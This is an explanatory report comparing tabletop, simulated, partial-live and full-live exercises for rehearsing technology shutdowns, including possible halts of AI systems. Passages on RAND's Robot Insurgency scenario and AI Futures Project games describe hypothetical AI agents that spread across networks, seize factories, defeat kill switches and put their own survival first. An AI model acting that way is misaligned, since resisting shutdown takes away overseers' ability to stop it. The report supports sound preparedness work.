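# Tabletop, simulated, partial-live and full-live exercises for rehearsing technology shutdowns

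## What it means to rehearse a shutdown, and the four formats

A shutdown exercise is a planned rehearsal of switching off a technology that people depend on. Hospitals practise working without electronic patient records, military bases cut their own mains power, and internet companies deliberately take whole regions of data centres out of service. They do this because an untested off switch may not work, and a plan for living without the technology may have gaps that nobody would notice by reading it. The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence, because a company or government might one day have to stop anything from one software agent to every running AI service. A real trial of stopping every service would be very expensive. Whether cheaper rehearsals could replace it depends on what each kind can check.

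A shutdown rehearsal has four things to check:

- The order. Somebody must have the authority to give it and must be within reach at the time. The people at the controls must receive the order, believe it and carry it out.
- The stop. The technology has to go off everywhere it was meant to go off, and stay off. A forgotten copy, an automatic restart or a device that keeps working offline can defeat an order that everyone obeyed.
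- The fallback, meaning the way people work while the technology is off: paper records, generators, staff doing the task by hand.
- The restart. The technology has to come back, in the right sequence, with the records from the gap put in order.

Emergency planners have written a great deal about the order, the fallback and the restart, but little about the stop. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard US government guidance on rehearsing computer failures. It divides a plan into activation, operation and reconstitution, which correspond roughly to the order, the fallback and the restart. It has no phase for the stop and hardly needs one, because its scenarios are power failures and fires, in which the technology has already gone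 off. Anyone who borrows from disaster planning to rehearse a deliberate shutdown has to add a check that the technology has stopped.

### Exercises, tests and the people who run them

An exercise is a planned rehearsal of a response, which an organisation runs to train its people and find weaknesses in its plan. A test is a check with a pass or fail result, such as whether a backup takes over within ten minutes. The two overlap, but standards bodies differ on how. *Societal security* (2013), the exercise standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), classes a test as a type of exercise whose aim includes a measurable pass or fail. For Grance and colleagues, an exercise simulates an emergency away from the systems in daily use, while a test measures a system in conditions as close to daily use as possible, for example by removing its power.

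A real switch-off would therefore be an exercise by ISO's definition and a test by NIST's. ISO's usage is more convenient for shutdowns, since a real one tries out people and machines together, and a single live exercise can contain a dozen tests. ISO also explains how to write objectives. Each names a participant, a performance, a condition and a criterion. For example, the depot clerks issue paper tickets, with the ticket machines off, within ten minutes.

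Controllers run the event, usually from a separate room called the control cell. They feed the participants injects, which are scripted pieces of news or events. In an example from Grance and colleagues, the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. The controllers work from a master list of injects, each with a set time, recipient, supposed sender, channel (such as phone or e-mail) and wording. Simulators play whoever is absent, such as the police, a supplier or an angry member of the public. Data collectors write down what people do.

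When the exercise ends, everyone meets for a debrief. The organisers then write an after-action report, which records the findings and what the organisation should correct. In the American system, an improvement plan accompanies the report and lists the corrective actions, who is responsible for each, and a timeline.

### What is real in each format

Shutdown rehearsals fall into four formats according to how much of the event is real. In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through what they would do in a scenario, and nobody operates anything. In a simulated exercise, staff do their real jobs in real time, while controllers, models or replica systems simulate the outage and the outside world. In a partial-live exercise, the organisers switch off real systems but limit the shutdown by place, system, users or time, and everything else keeps running. In a full-live exercise, they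 switch off everything inside a declared test boundary, including critical functions.

| Format | Decisions | Staff work | Equipment | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Spoken, not carried out | Described | None in use | Imagined |
| Simulated | Made in real time | Real, at desks or in a command post | Models and replicas of the technology | Supplied by controllers |
| Partial-live | Real | Real | Real | Real, but limited by place, system, users or time |
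| Full-live | Real | Real | Real | Real for everything inside the boundary |

The biggest difference in the table is between simulated and partial-live exercises. Tabletop and simulated exercises bring to light only the failures that someone knew enough to script and the mistakes that participants make. In partial-live and full-live exercises, the equipment can also fail in ways nobody had thought of.

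### Drawing the test boundary

Whether an exercise is full-live or partial-live depends on where the boundary is drawn. When a military base cuts its own mains supply, the exercise is full-live for the base, because its clinic, kitchens and communications all lose power together. It is only partial-live for the country, because the nearby town still has light, fuel suppliers can still pump, and the commander can borrow a generator. The generator is an example of outside help, which means staff, capacity or services that a switched-off area draws from areas still running. A base that passes has shown that it can manage a blackout while its neighbours have power. Whether it could also manage a national blackout depends on how much outside help it used.

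Organisers can shrink an exercise's boundary without appearing to. A hospital that turns off patient records but leaves the pharmacy's copy running has run a partial-live exercise, even if it announced a full-live one, and may miss problems in the pharmacy. Duration is also a boundary, since a four-hour shutdown will not show what would run out on the second day.

Official guidance uses a related idea, the scope of an exercise. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), from FEMA, the US federal agency for disaster response, defines scope by the type of exercise, level of participation, duration and location. These mostly describe the participants, so two exercises can have the same scope, with the same agencies in the same town for the same eight hours, and differ completely in what was shut down.

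### Why a "full-scale" exercise usually switches nothing off

The FEMA document, the main American doctrine on exercises, sorts them into two types. Discussion-based exercises include seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games. Operations-based exercises include drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises, all of which require some response in real time. A drill practises one function in one organisation. In a functional exercise, managers and their staffs work under realistic pressure, but the movement of ambulances and supplies is usually simulated. In a full-scale exercise, the ambulances and supplies actually move.

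Tabletop exercises carry over from FEMA's list unchanged, and a functional exercise corresponds to a simulated one. Planners also speak of a command-post exercise, which Grance and colleagues describe as very similar to a functional exercise, with a focus on senior managers' decisions. The "full-scale" exercise is harder to match. FEMA calls it the most complex and resource-intensive type, and it often involves several agencies and jurisdictions, but the emergency is still scripted. Controllers in a simulation cell inject the events, and the master list drives what the players do. FEMA warns organisers to watch the safety of props and special effects, and the equipment it suggests includes smoke machines and mannequins. A full-scale blackout exercise might send real fire engines through streets where every lamp is lit. FEMA does not forbid organisers to cut the power, but its definition does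 not require it, and they normally do not.

Other sources define these terms differently, but their definitions don't include a real outage either. Grance and colleagues define a full-scale exercise as one that covers every element of a plan in a simulated environment. US banks follow a business continuity booklet from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the banking regulators. In its 2019 edition, as quoted in CoNetrix's *Updated FFIEC Guidance*, a full-scale exercise "simulates full use of available resources (personnel and systems)" and leads to a full recovery of business processes. A limited-scale exercise does the same for selected processes. A bank could satisfy that wording by recovering everything at a second site while the first continues to serve customers. The "live play" exercise in British guidance also aims to closely replicate real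 events.

Official vocabulary has no common name for partial-live and full-live exercises, and the nearest equivalents are classed as tests. Grance and colleagues let a test cover anything from a single component to all the systems that support a plan, and they prefer testing the systems in daily use to testing copies where feasible. Another NIST publication, on protecting sensitive information, comes closer. In a passage reproduced in Truyo's *IR.L2-3.6.3*, it lists ways to test an organisation's response to security incidents, including simulations "both parallel and full interrupt". In ordinary trade usage, a parallel test runs the backup beside the live system, and a full-interruption test turns the live system off so that the backup has to carry the load. Calling the second a simulation is odd and could mislead readers, because a live system is actually turned off.

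An organisation that claims to be prepared can truthfully say it held a full-scale exercise even if it has never turned the technology off.

### One payment system in all four formats

Suppose a city runs its own payment system, which collects bus fares and rents, and pays out welfare benefits and city staff wages. Engineers suspect that a fault is corrupting the balances, and the city has to shut the system down for a day. The city would rehearse this shutdown differently in each format.

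In the tabletop exercise, the treasurer, the head of IT, the transport manager and a press officer spend a morning with a facilitator. The British government's *Exercising Best Practice* (2024) contains a sample script that would need little change. An organisation loses all its computer systems on the first working day after a bank holiday, with some senior managers out of reach, and the players must confirm that every employee will still receive their monthly salary on the usual date. Ten minutes later, the players receive an inject in which managers direct all users to log off and close their equipment as a precaution. The city's treasurer and head of IT may discover that each believed the other could sign such an order, which is a useful finding for a morning's work. They learn nothing about the shutdown itself, because nobody logs off. If an engineer says the system takes five minutes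 to shut down, that figure goes into the notes as though someone had measured it.

In the simulated exercise, staff sit at their own desks in front of a replica of the payment screen, which the controllers turn off at nine o'clock. Simulators phone in as a bus driver with a queue, a landlord and a reporter. An inject delays the van carrying the paper vouchers. The city can now measure how long the order takes to reach each depot and how many claimants one clerk can handle by hand. These measurements are useful, but only as reliable as the replica. For example, the real ticket readers on the buses might store card payments when they lose their connection and send them later. If the people who built the replica did not know this, its readers will stop on command, and the after-action report will record a clean shutdown.

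A partial-live exercise would find the error. The city turns off the real system for two bus routes and one benefits office from ten until two on a Tuesday, and the readers on those buses keep charging cards. The clerks hand real vouchers to claimants, and some shops refuse them. At two o'clock the restart processes four hours of stored payments, some of them twice. The exercise reveals these problems even if nobody predicted them. But a partial shutdown is easier to manage than a full one, because passengers without cash can walk to the next route, the benefits office can borrow clerks from across town, and the engineers have only one site to look after.

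In the full-live exercise, the city switches everything off for the whole day, including wage payments. There is no unaffected route nearby to use instead, and every office needs the same few engineers and the same stock of vouchers. Some failures can occur or be seen only when a switch-off covers most or all of a system, and of the four formats only this one can reveal them for the city. The exercise still covers only the city's own systems. National banks keep working and shops still take cards, so it shows little about how a country would manage without payments.

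FEMA advises organisations to work up to complex exercises over several years, with each exercise building on the one before, and Grance and colleagues would normally hold exercises before tests. Organisations rehearsing a shutdown have a further reason to follow that order, because a live exercise can hurt people, for example by leaving a claimant without money for food. ISO asks the manager of an exercise programme to work out the likely effect on operations, estimate what would happen if an actual incident struck during the exercise, and get approval from top management before going ahead. Grance and colleagues tell the director of a functional exercise to end it at once if a real emergency occurs. One announcement can end a tabletop or simulated exercise, but a live exercise is over only when the system is running again, so the organisers have to rely on the restart before they know whether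 it works.

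## Tabletop exercises

Most organisations start with a tabletop exercise because it takes a few hours and leaves every system running. It is mainly useful for checking who would give the shutdown order, how the order would reach the people at the controls, and whether the law allows it.

### How a tabletop runs

The organisers first write objectives narrow enough to meet in a morning, such as "Find out who can shut down the hospital's drug-dispensing system at night, and how to reach them." An objective like "Improve our readiness" gives the facilitator nothing to work towards. The objectives also determine who needs to attend, which in this example includes the night manager.

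They then write a scenario that forces the decision. In a shutdown exercise, leaving the system on must look dangerous and turning it off must look expensive. If one choice is obviously better, the players will choose it within a minute and learn little.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes two-hour exercises on crises involving artificial intelligence. Ten to 16 players act as the senior officials who advise the US president, and they need no preparation. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players assume that the rest of the world is much as it is today.

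Players receive new information in two turns. In the first, an expert briefs them on the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator, who plays the National Security Advisor, then leads them through a discussion of their goals, their options and the possible consequences. In the second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the discussion. A company rehearsing its own plans might instead send players a message every ten or fifteen minutes, each taking away something they were relying on. For example, players might learn that the only manager who can sign the order is on a flight.

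Much of a facilitator's work is asking follow-up questions. When a player says "we'd shut it down", the facilitator asks who gives the order, to whom, in what form, and what happens if that person refuses. Junior staff need encouragement to speak up, because an engineer may know that the director is wrong and keep quiet.

In the debrief, RAND's facilitator asks the players to judge their first decisions in hindsight. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. Notetakers record the needs that players state and those their discussion implies. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs and write the after-action report. The report helps only if someone acts on it, and governments did not act on the warnings from Cygnus, a British pandemic exercise, or Hurricane Pam, an American hurricane exercise.

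### What talking can and cannot reveal

A tabletop reveals a problem when two people in the room give different answers to the same question, or when nobody has an answer. That covers many of the ways in which a shutdown order can fail:

- Nobody has the authority, as with the city treasurer and head of IT who each thought the other could sign the order.
- Two plans contradict each other. One hospital plans to send its patients to a neighbour during an outage, and the neighbour plans to send its patients to the first.
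- The contact list is missing, out of date, or stored on the system that everyone has just agreed to turn off.
- Legal powers are unclear. A regulator's lawyer says the agency can suspend a running service, and the company's lawyer says that the law covers only new products.

It is better to find these problems in a tabletop than during an emergency. But a tabletop can't reveal a mistake that everyone in the room shares. Suppose a hospital's staff all believe that the emergency generator supplies the whole building, but the builders of a new wing connected it only to the mains. The facilitator announces a power cut, the facilities manager says that the generator starts within seconds, and the discussion moves on to staffing. The facilitator has no reason to object, because the scenario's writer also relied on the facilities manager. The after-action report then lists the generator as a strength,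 and the staff become more certain of it. If the hospital cut its mains supply, the lights in the new wing would go out at once. Robert McMahon, a Pentagon official, made a similar point about military bases when he compared tabletops with pulling the plug.

Organisers can catch some mistaken assumptions by asking "how do you know?" whenever a player states a fact about equipment. The notetaker marks each answer as measured, documented or assumed, and lists the assumptions for later testing. Inviting the people who maintain the equipment also helps. An electrician may know about a new wing, for example, but one who relies on an inaccurate wiring diagram will repeat its errors and sound more authoritative than the other players.

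### What participants learn, and whether it lasts

Much of the research on tabletops comes from health care and mostly measures participants' knowledge and confidence, with mixed results. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 18 of 29 residents (doctors training in a specialty) took part in a disaster tabletop. Their confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, but scores on a test of medical knowledge only went from 63% to 64%, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone who answered the second survey agreed that the tabletop was an effective way to teach. The sample was very small, and the two surveys did not cover the same people. The first was answered by 22 residents, including at least four who did not attend, and the second by 13.

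*Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* reported that nurses at small and medium-sized hospitals had a significantly higher average knowledge score after the programme than before it. An earlier tabletop on SARS, a respiratory disease, had also raised public health workers' knowledge. Such gains may depend partly on how closely the test follows the exercise, since people who have just spent a morning discussing SARS will probably do well on questions about it.

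The best evidence on whether learning lasts comes from a review, *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, but it mixes tabletops with courses and other training. Of the 33 studies that measured knowledge, 20 used tests before and after. None had an untrained control group, though one compared classroom with broadcast training and found equal improvement. Five studies tested people again later and found that knowledge was still higher up to 12 months afterwards, but their programmes lasted between 14 hours and four weeks, much longer than a typical tabletop. The response rates are also unknown, so the people who had forgotten the most may not have replied.

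The Kirkpatrick model, a common scheme for evaluating training, offers a better design in theory. It has four levels: whether participants liked the training, whether they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets better results. *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses during a competitive tabletop exercise* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to a programme for 90 nurses from 30 Chinese healthcare institutions. The first two levels need only a questionnaire. The last two matter most for shutdowns, and measuring them would mean comparing teams that had held a tabletop with teams that had not during a real shutdown.

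### Staff time and cost

The main cost of a tabletop is the participants' time. Girven counts 52 runs of RAND's AI exercises and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 27 hours per run, equivalent to 13 or 14 people playing for two hours. Hu and colleagues' programme took 90 nurses 270 minutes each, or about 400 hours in total. At $150 per participant hour, one RAND run would cost about $4,000 in participants' time and the nurses' programme about $60,000.

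These figures exclude the time of the people who write the scenario, take notes and produce the report. For a new scenario, that time can easily exceed the players' time. Reusing a scenario spreads that work over more sessions, and RAND kept its format short so that it could repeat each scenario with different groups. RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published their report in October.

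*Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*, by Zhuge and colleagues, found that shortages of staff, money and equipment all hinder practical exercises. A tabletop needs no equipment and costs much less than an exercise that does, but it still takes senior people away from their jobs for a morning.

### The US government's AI tabletops

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect computer networks and essential services, ran two tabletops on AI incidents in 2024. It held them through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry and foreign governments. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes the first, a four-hour exercise at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. The scenario was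 a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system.

The first exercise helped shape a draft playbook for how government and companies should work together on AI security incidents. The second tested the draft with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their systems. This sequence is sensible because a written plan gives players something specific to disagree with. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* also offers the scenarios for others to use.

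CISA designed these exercises to find ways of sharing information, compare companies' response procedures, and improve response plans and resilience, not to rehearse a shutdown. It does not report that anyone ordered an AI system to stop during the exercises. By CISA's definition, an incident disrupts the system's behaviour and "requires intervention", which could include turning it off, but the exercises' published aims do not include establishing who could make that decision or how long it would take.

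### RAND's rogue AI scenario

The Robot Insurgency exercises came much closer to rehearsing a shutdown. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that are acting on their own, have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

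In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and cut critical infrastructure off from attack. They could only recommend this, since they were playing the president's advisers, and Smith and colleagues report several things that held them back:

- They did not know who was attacking. An attack by China called for military readiness, whereas a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and the players thought it would be very hard to do both. Isolating suspect data centres made sense in either case.
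- They had no list of the machines in use or of the infrastructure most at risk, and fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors.
- Private companies make and run most of these systems, some of them abroad, and the players knew of no quick way to coordinate with them.
- A shutdown switch might not work on a machine that the AI had already taken over, so some players wanted switches physically built in. In two runs, the players also worried about security and civil rights if many products had such switches.
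- They could not estimate how much a shutdown would harm the economy and the public.

In one run, the players added that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks they would need to send their instructions. They wanted a separate, trusted channel, which a government could buy and test well before any crisis.

These gaps are plausible, but the evidence for them is what the players believed. Smith and colleagues count only 17 current or former government officials among the 50 participants, and the rest were analysts. The third run had just one official. The current officials came from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Smith and colleagues do not mention any from Homeland Security, which includes CISA. If CISA has a useful list of vulnerable infrastructure, the players might not have known about it. Players'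 limited knowledge can lead a tabletop to report gaps that do not exist, as well as to miss real ones.

The design also limits what the exercise can show about a halt. The scenario already had the government considering a shutdown of digital systems, so the players' interest in one does not show that officials would think of it unprompted. The second turn was also the same whatever players recommended in the first, so the exercise could not show whether a shutdown would have worked. A group that called for an immediate shutdown still found, a week later in the scenario, that the AI agents had spread around the world. Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which players would criticise a ready-made playbook. That would be a better way to rehearse shutdowns, because players could look for missing steps in a specific plan instead of listing what they wished they had.

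### When the developer is a national asset

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three tabletops in Germany, the Netherlands and France, a joint project of RAND Europe, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

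This was a misuse scenario, in which the AI does what criminals ask. Shamir and colleagues do not list a shutdown among the six issues that dominated the discussions, and the closest proposal was to restrict access to the model. Several of the obstacles would also apply to a shutdown. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating the situation instead of responding to it. They could not check the model's risks themselves and had to rely on the developer's account. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product.

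The second turn introduced a competing model of equal ability with few safety restrictions. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. Ministers could at least put pressure on the company that ran the first model, but they had no such leverage over the second and would have had nobody to send a halt order to.

### Games in which someone plays the AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a longer kind of tabletop in which one player plays the AI. Its forecast *AI 2027*, which describes AI systems more capable than people arriving by the end of 2027, drew on about 25 tabletops. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen players, including a US president and a rogue AI, played by Adler. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months. Dice decided the AI's values, and Adler rolled an AI that would put its own survival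 ahead of humanity's good.

In a tabletop exercise, a person can play an AI that resists being turned off. This makes the format attractive for thinking about a halt, because participants have to carry out the shutdown against an opponent. But the AI's plans are limited by the player's ability, and Adler, who played the AI, says his were probably worse than a real superintelligence's. If the player finds a way around a shutdown, engineers can check whether the same trick would work on real systems. A successful shutdown may only mean that the player ran out of ideas.

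Other AI tabletops have mostly explored policy. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says that it has run hundreds of them on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report proposals for disease surveillance and counterintelligence. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, came out of a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office and is intended as groundwork for more detailed planning. Exercises like these can help governments decide when they would want to stop an AI system, but rehearsing the shutdown itself would require a shutdown plan and the engineers who would carry it out.

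## Simulated exercises

In a simulated exercise, staff do their usual jobs in real time, so a shutdown order has to reach them through busy phone lines and crowded inboxes while they are doing something else, as it would in a real shutdown. A tabletop omits these obstacles, because a participant can give the order in one sentence to everyone in the room.

### How the simulation works

Return to the city that has to shut down its payment system. One order might pass through the exercise like this:

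1. The treasurer phones a bus depot and tells the manager to turn off the ticket machines.
2. The call goes to the simulation cell, where a simulator playing the depot manager asks for the order in writing.
3. The treasurer's office drafts the order while three other calls wait.
4. A controller notes when the written order arrives and works out what the delay cost, such as how many more passengers paid the wrong fare.
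5. Simulators phone the treasurer's office as some of those passengers, and then as a reporter asking why the machines were still on.

*Exercise Plan* (2025), the official American template, has simulators act semi-independently within their assigned roles, such as reporters or victims' relatives. For example, a simulator can improvise an angry passenger's questions but can't decide that the ticket machines have failed.

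Controllers use a script or a model to decide what happens next. In a scripted exercise, the same event comes next whatever the players do, which makes the exercise easy to run and gives every team something to do. A model calculates the next event from the players' decisions, so a slow order can lead to more damage than a fast one, but the result depends on the model's assumptions. Controllers using a script have to improvise when players depart from it. *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected* (Riecker, 2020) advises them to notice early when players stray and give them "a gentle nudge". A nudge can keep an expensive exercise on track, but it can also hide a finding, because players who ignore the plan in an exercise may well ignore it in an emergency.

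The largest American examples are the TOPOFF ("Top Officials") exercises, which Congress required as rehearsals for responding to terrorist attacks. For TOPOFF 3, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created a closed-circuit television news channel, which broadcast for four to eight hours a day and which controllers used to feed information to the players (DHS Office of Inspector General, *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise*, 2005). The organisers called TOPOFF 3 a full-scale exercise because rescue crews were actually deployed, but it counts here as simulated because every attack was scripted.

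Large simulated exercises are expensive. According to Relias Media's *TOPOFF exercise includes chemicals, airborne plague*, TOPOFF 3 had about 10,000 participants and cost about $16 million, or about $1,600 per participant. The full cost may have been higher, since states complained to inspectors that nobody reimbursed their in-kind expenses.

Simulated exercises also carry a risk, absent from tabletops, that people will mistake practice messages for real ones. Players in TOPOFF 3 received invented intelligence through the same channels as real intelligence, and the organisers took great care to keep the two apart. In a shutdown exercise, an operator who did not know about the rehearsal could receive the practice order and obey it.

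### What real time reveals

TOPOFF 2, held in May 2003, simulated a radioactive bomb in Seattle and an outbreak of plague in Chicago. The government's public summary, *Top Officials (TOPOFF) Exercise Series* (2003), describes how 64 hospitals tried to report their beds, staff and supplies. Calls overwhelmed the phone system in at least one location, and three amateur radio operators had to maintain its communications. Faxes to many recipients took up to two hours. Staff copied figures onto a form by hand and faxed it to a collection point, where others added them up on a second form and typed the totals into a computer.

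In a tabletop exercise, a player would have said "we'd notify the hospitals" and the discussion would have moved on. Two hours is a long time for a shutdown order to arrive if the technology is doing harm.

The phones are also an exception to the rule that simulated exercises uncover only scripted failures and players' mistakes. The players used real phones, so the exercise produced a real volume of calls, which the organisers had not anticipated. A simulated exercise can therefore find unknown faults in any real equipment that the players use. If controllers give players special exercise phones, the exercise cannot find faults in the real ones.

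Messages also went missing or contradicted each other. In TOPOFF 2, the hospitals' control centre did not always know that commanders at the bomb site had halted the rescue. In Illinois, different authorities gave different advice about who should take preventive medicine and when. Relias Media's *TOPOFF showdown* describes how, in TOPOFF 3, conflicting messages about masks for health workers caused confusion and exposed a possible conflict between the policies of the federal public health and workplace safety agencies.

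After Seattle and the surrounding county raised their own threat levels in TOPOFF 2, other places were unsure of theirs, partly because officials spoke of the "national threat level" even when a change covered only one region. A vaguely worded shutdown order could cause the same confusion. An operator in one region who hears that "the system is going down" might switch off equipment that was supposed to keep running, or assume the order was meant for somebody else.

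TOPOFF 3 also produced confusion over who was in charge. DHS had issued a new national response plan three months earlier, and participants mixed up two senior posts in it, one representing the Secretary of Homeland Security and one managing federal aid for the president. Some went back to the older plans. State requests for help went through without either official knowing, and federal agencies often cancelled tasks without telling state and local authorities. Federal agencies also sent New Jersey a 10,000-bed mobile hospital that participants said nobody had requested, and state officials did not know who was supposed to staff or pay for it. Participants in a tabletop might have noticed that the two job descriptions overlapped, but a tabletop would have been much less likely to produce the mishandled requests, which depended on many offices acting at once.

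### When the script supplies the result

Simulated exercises can also produce successes that would not happen in an emergency. Suppose a hospital manager phones a neighbouring hospital and asks it to take 20 patients. The simulator who answers agrees, because nothing in her instructions suggests otherwise, and the after-action report records that the transfer plan works. Exercise planners call this an artificiality, meaning a feature of the exercise that a real emergency would not have. The TOPOFF exercises had several:

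- Help arrived too soon. Participants in TOPOFF 3 said that large federal resources appeared unrealistically early. In a real attack, the joint field offices that coordinate federal help would have opened after six or seven days. The exercise lasted five.
- The organisers bent the story to involve someone. By law, the armed forces could help only after a state had exhausted its own resources, and the TOPOFF 3 attacks would not have done that. State planners said the scenario "created an artificiality" to bring the military in.
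- Players knew too much. Many of the rescuers in Seattle already knew that the bomb was radioactive, so the exercise could not establish how long they would have taken to find out.
- The exercise ended too early. When TOPOFF 2 stopped, much less than half of the infected population had reached the medical system. Hospitals in one TOPOFF exercise could not test whether their emergency departments would run out of supplies, according to *Terrorism drill shows ED response plan flaws*.
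- Players moved faster than the script. In TOPOFF 2000, the president's emergency declaration came sooner than the scenario's writers expected. The National Response Team, the federal group that handles chemical and oil spills, complained in its *Exercise TOPOFF 2000 and National Capital Region (NCR) After-Action Report* (2001) that its members never fully played their part.

A shutdown exercise can be distorted in similar ways, for example when spare parts arrive within the hour, players already know which system is at fault, or the exercise ends before the paper forms run out. The National Response Team also warned of the opposite error, saying that artificial conditions may have caused confusion that a real emergency would not.

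Organisers can limit the damage by listing beforehand everything the simulators will supply. If the list includes "neighbouring hospitals have beds", the after-action report can't count a successful transfer as evidence that they do. Surprising participants also helps. *Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness* criticises mass-casualty exercises as "highly choreographed, pre-scheduled events" and describes an unannounced alternative, piloted at nine hospitals, that runs in real time through the first 75 minutes. But 75 minutes is too short for supplies to run out. TOPOFF 2's organisers instead briefed participants on the scenario in advance so that they would learn as much as possible. This was reasonable for training, but it made the exercise less useful for finding out what an unprepared official would do.

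### Replica systems

A simulated exercise can include machines as well as people if engineers build a replica that the players can switch off without harming anyone. There are three common kinds.

Engineers try out changes on a staging copy, which is a second installation of the software. It runs the same program as the live system, but usually with invented data, fewer computers and little traffic. Engineers can stop the copy, check that every part has stopped, and practise restarting it.

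A hardware-in-the-loop testbed connects a real device to a computer model of everything around it. To rehearse the shutdown of a power station, engineers might feed the station's real controller simulated readings of voltage and temperature. When the controller sends a command to open a breaker, the model calculates the effect and returns new readings within a fraction of a second. The controller behaves as it would in the power station, and the engineers can give it readings that would be dangerous to produce with real equipment.

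The third kind is a small working version of the whole system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built one on Plum Island, off Long Island, New York, for its RADICS programme. According to the Information Trust Institute's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online*, DARPA set up the programme in 2016 to help restore power after a cyberattack. The programme addressed black starts, in which operators restart a grid, or part of one, that has lost all power. They start one generator, use it to energise a line to the next station, and work outwards along a line of stations called a cranking path.

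From 1 to 7 November 2018, grid operators and security researchers took part in an exercise based on a fictional attack that had cut power across the country for weeks (Defense One, 2018). They had 18 substations, two command centres and two sources of generation, according to a participant quoted by Sophos, a security company. The lines carried 13,200 volts but were not connected to the wider grid (E&E News, *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*). Two mock utilities had to restore power one substation at a time and synchronise their systems while the organisers kept attacking them (CyberScoop). One attack tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations. Stan McHann, who had spent years developing software for power grids, told Newman (2018) that he heard them go off one after another, a sound he had never heard before.

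Engineers can deliberately break a replica, which they could never do to a city's grid. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme for DARPA, told E&E News that "we try to make this as painful as possible" to find the limits of the tools. The organisers also added an emergency order from the Department of Energy to power one building first and keep it on, which interfered with the normal restart sequence. Such an order could complicate any large restart, and operators can practise handling it repeatedly on a replica.

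### What a replica leaves out

The building in the emergency order was a disused laboratory. Plum Island's working laboratory had its own grid, E&E News notes, so the exercise could not interrupt its work. This made the exercise safe but also left the test grid without ordinary customers. When power returns to a real town after a long outage, heaters and refrigerators start at once and draw far more power than usual, which can trip the breakers again. Engineers can imitate that surge with artificial loads, but they have to guess its size.

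The Plum Island exercises were also much smaller than a national restart would be. DARPA's own description, quoted in Law in Action's *The Nightmare of Keeping the Lights On*, calls the substations "miniaturized" and says they had safeguards to protect equipment and operators. A national grid has thousands of substations, with many more companies and far more staff to coordinate. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* points out that utilities have never had to restart a grid together after a cyberattack, when phones and the internet might also be down. The exercises are therefore useful evidence on a problem with little other evidence, but nobody can check how well they predict a real restart.

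The most serious gap in a replica is whatever its builders did not know about, like the card payments stored in the city's ticket readers. Live systems accumulate temporary fixes, undocumented connections and outside users who never told anyone they depended on the service. The builders often work from the same diagrams as the writers of the shutdown plan, so the replica and the plan can contain the same mistakes.

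### How much realism an exercise needs

People who build realistic exercises often say that realism makes the exercises work. The participant quoted by Sophos said that Plum Island had "a realism that you don't really find in lab environments" and that it made his team rethink its approach. Research on medical training, where teachers have compared cheap and expensive simulators for years, suggests that realism matters much less than these accounts claim.

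Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, reviewed 24 studies comparing high-fidelity simulators, such as computerised mannequins, with simple ones for teaching skills including resuscitation, surgical techniques, and listening to hearts and lungs. Both kinds of simulator improved performance compared with no training, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the high-fidelity ones. A later meta-analysis of advanced life support training by Cheng and colleagues (2015) found that high-fidelity mannequins had a moderate benefit for skills at the end of the course, but no significant benefit for knowledge or for skills later on.

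Hamstra and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, proposed dropping the word "fidelity" because it covers both physical resemblance (how much the simulator looks and feels like the real thing) and functional task alignment (whether using it requires the same actions and decisions as the real task). For example, a piece of foam can be good for practising stitching even though it doesn't look much like skin.

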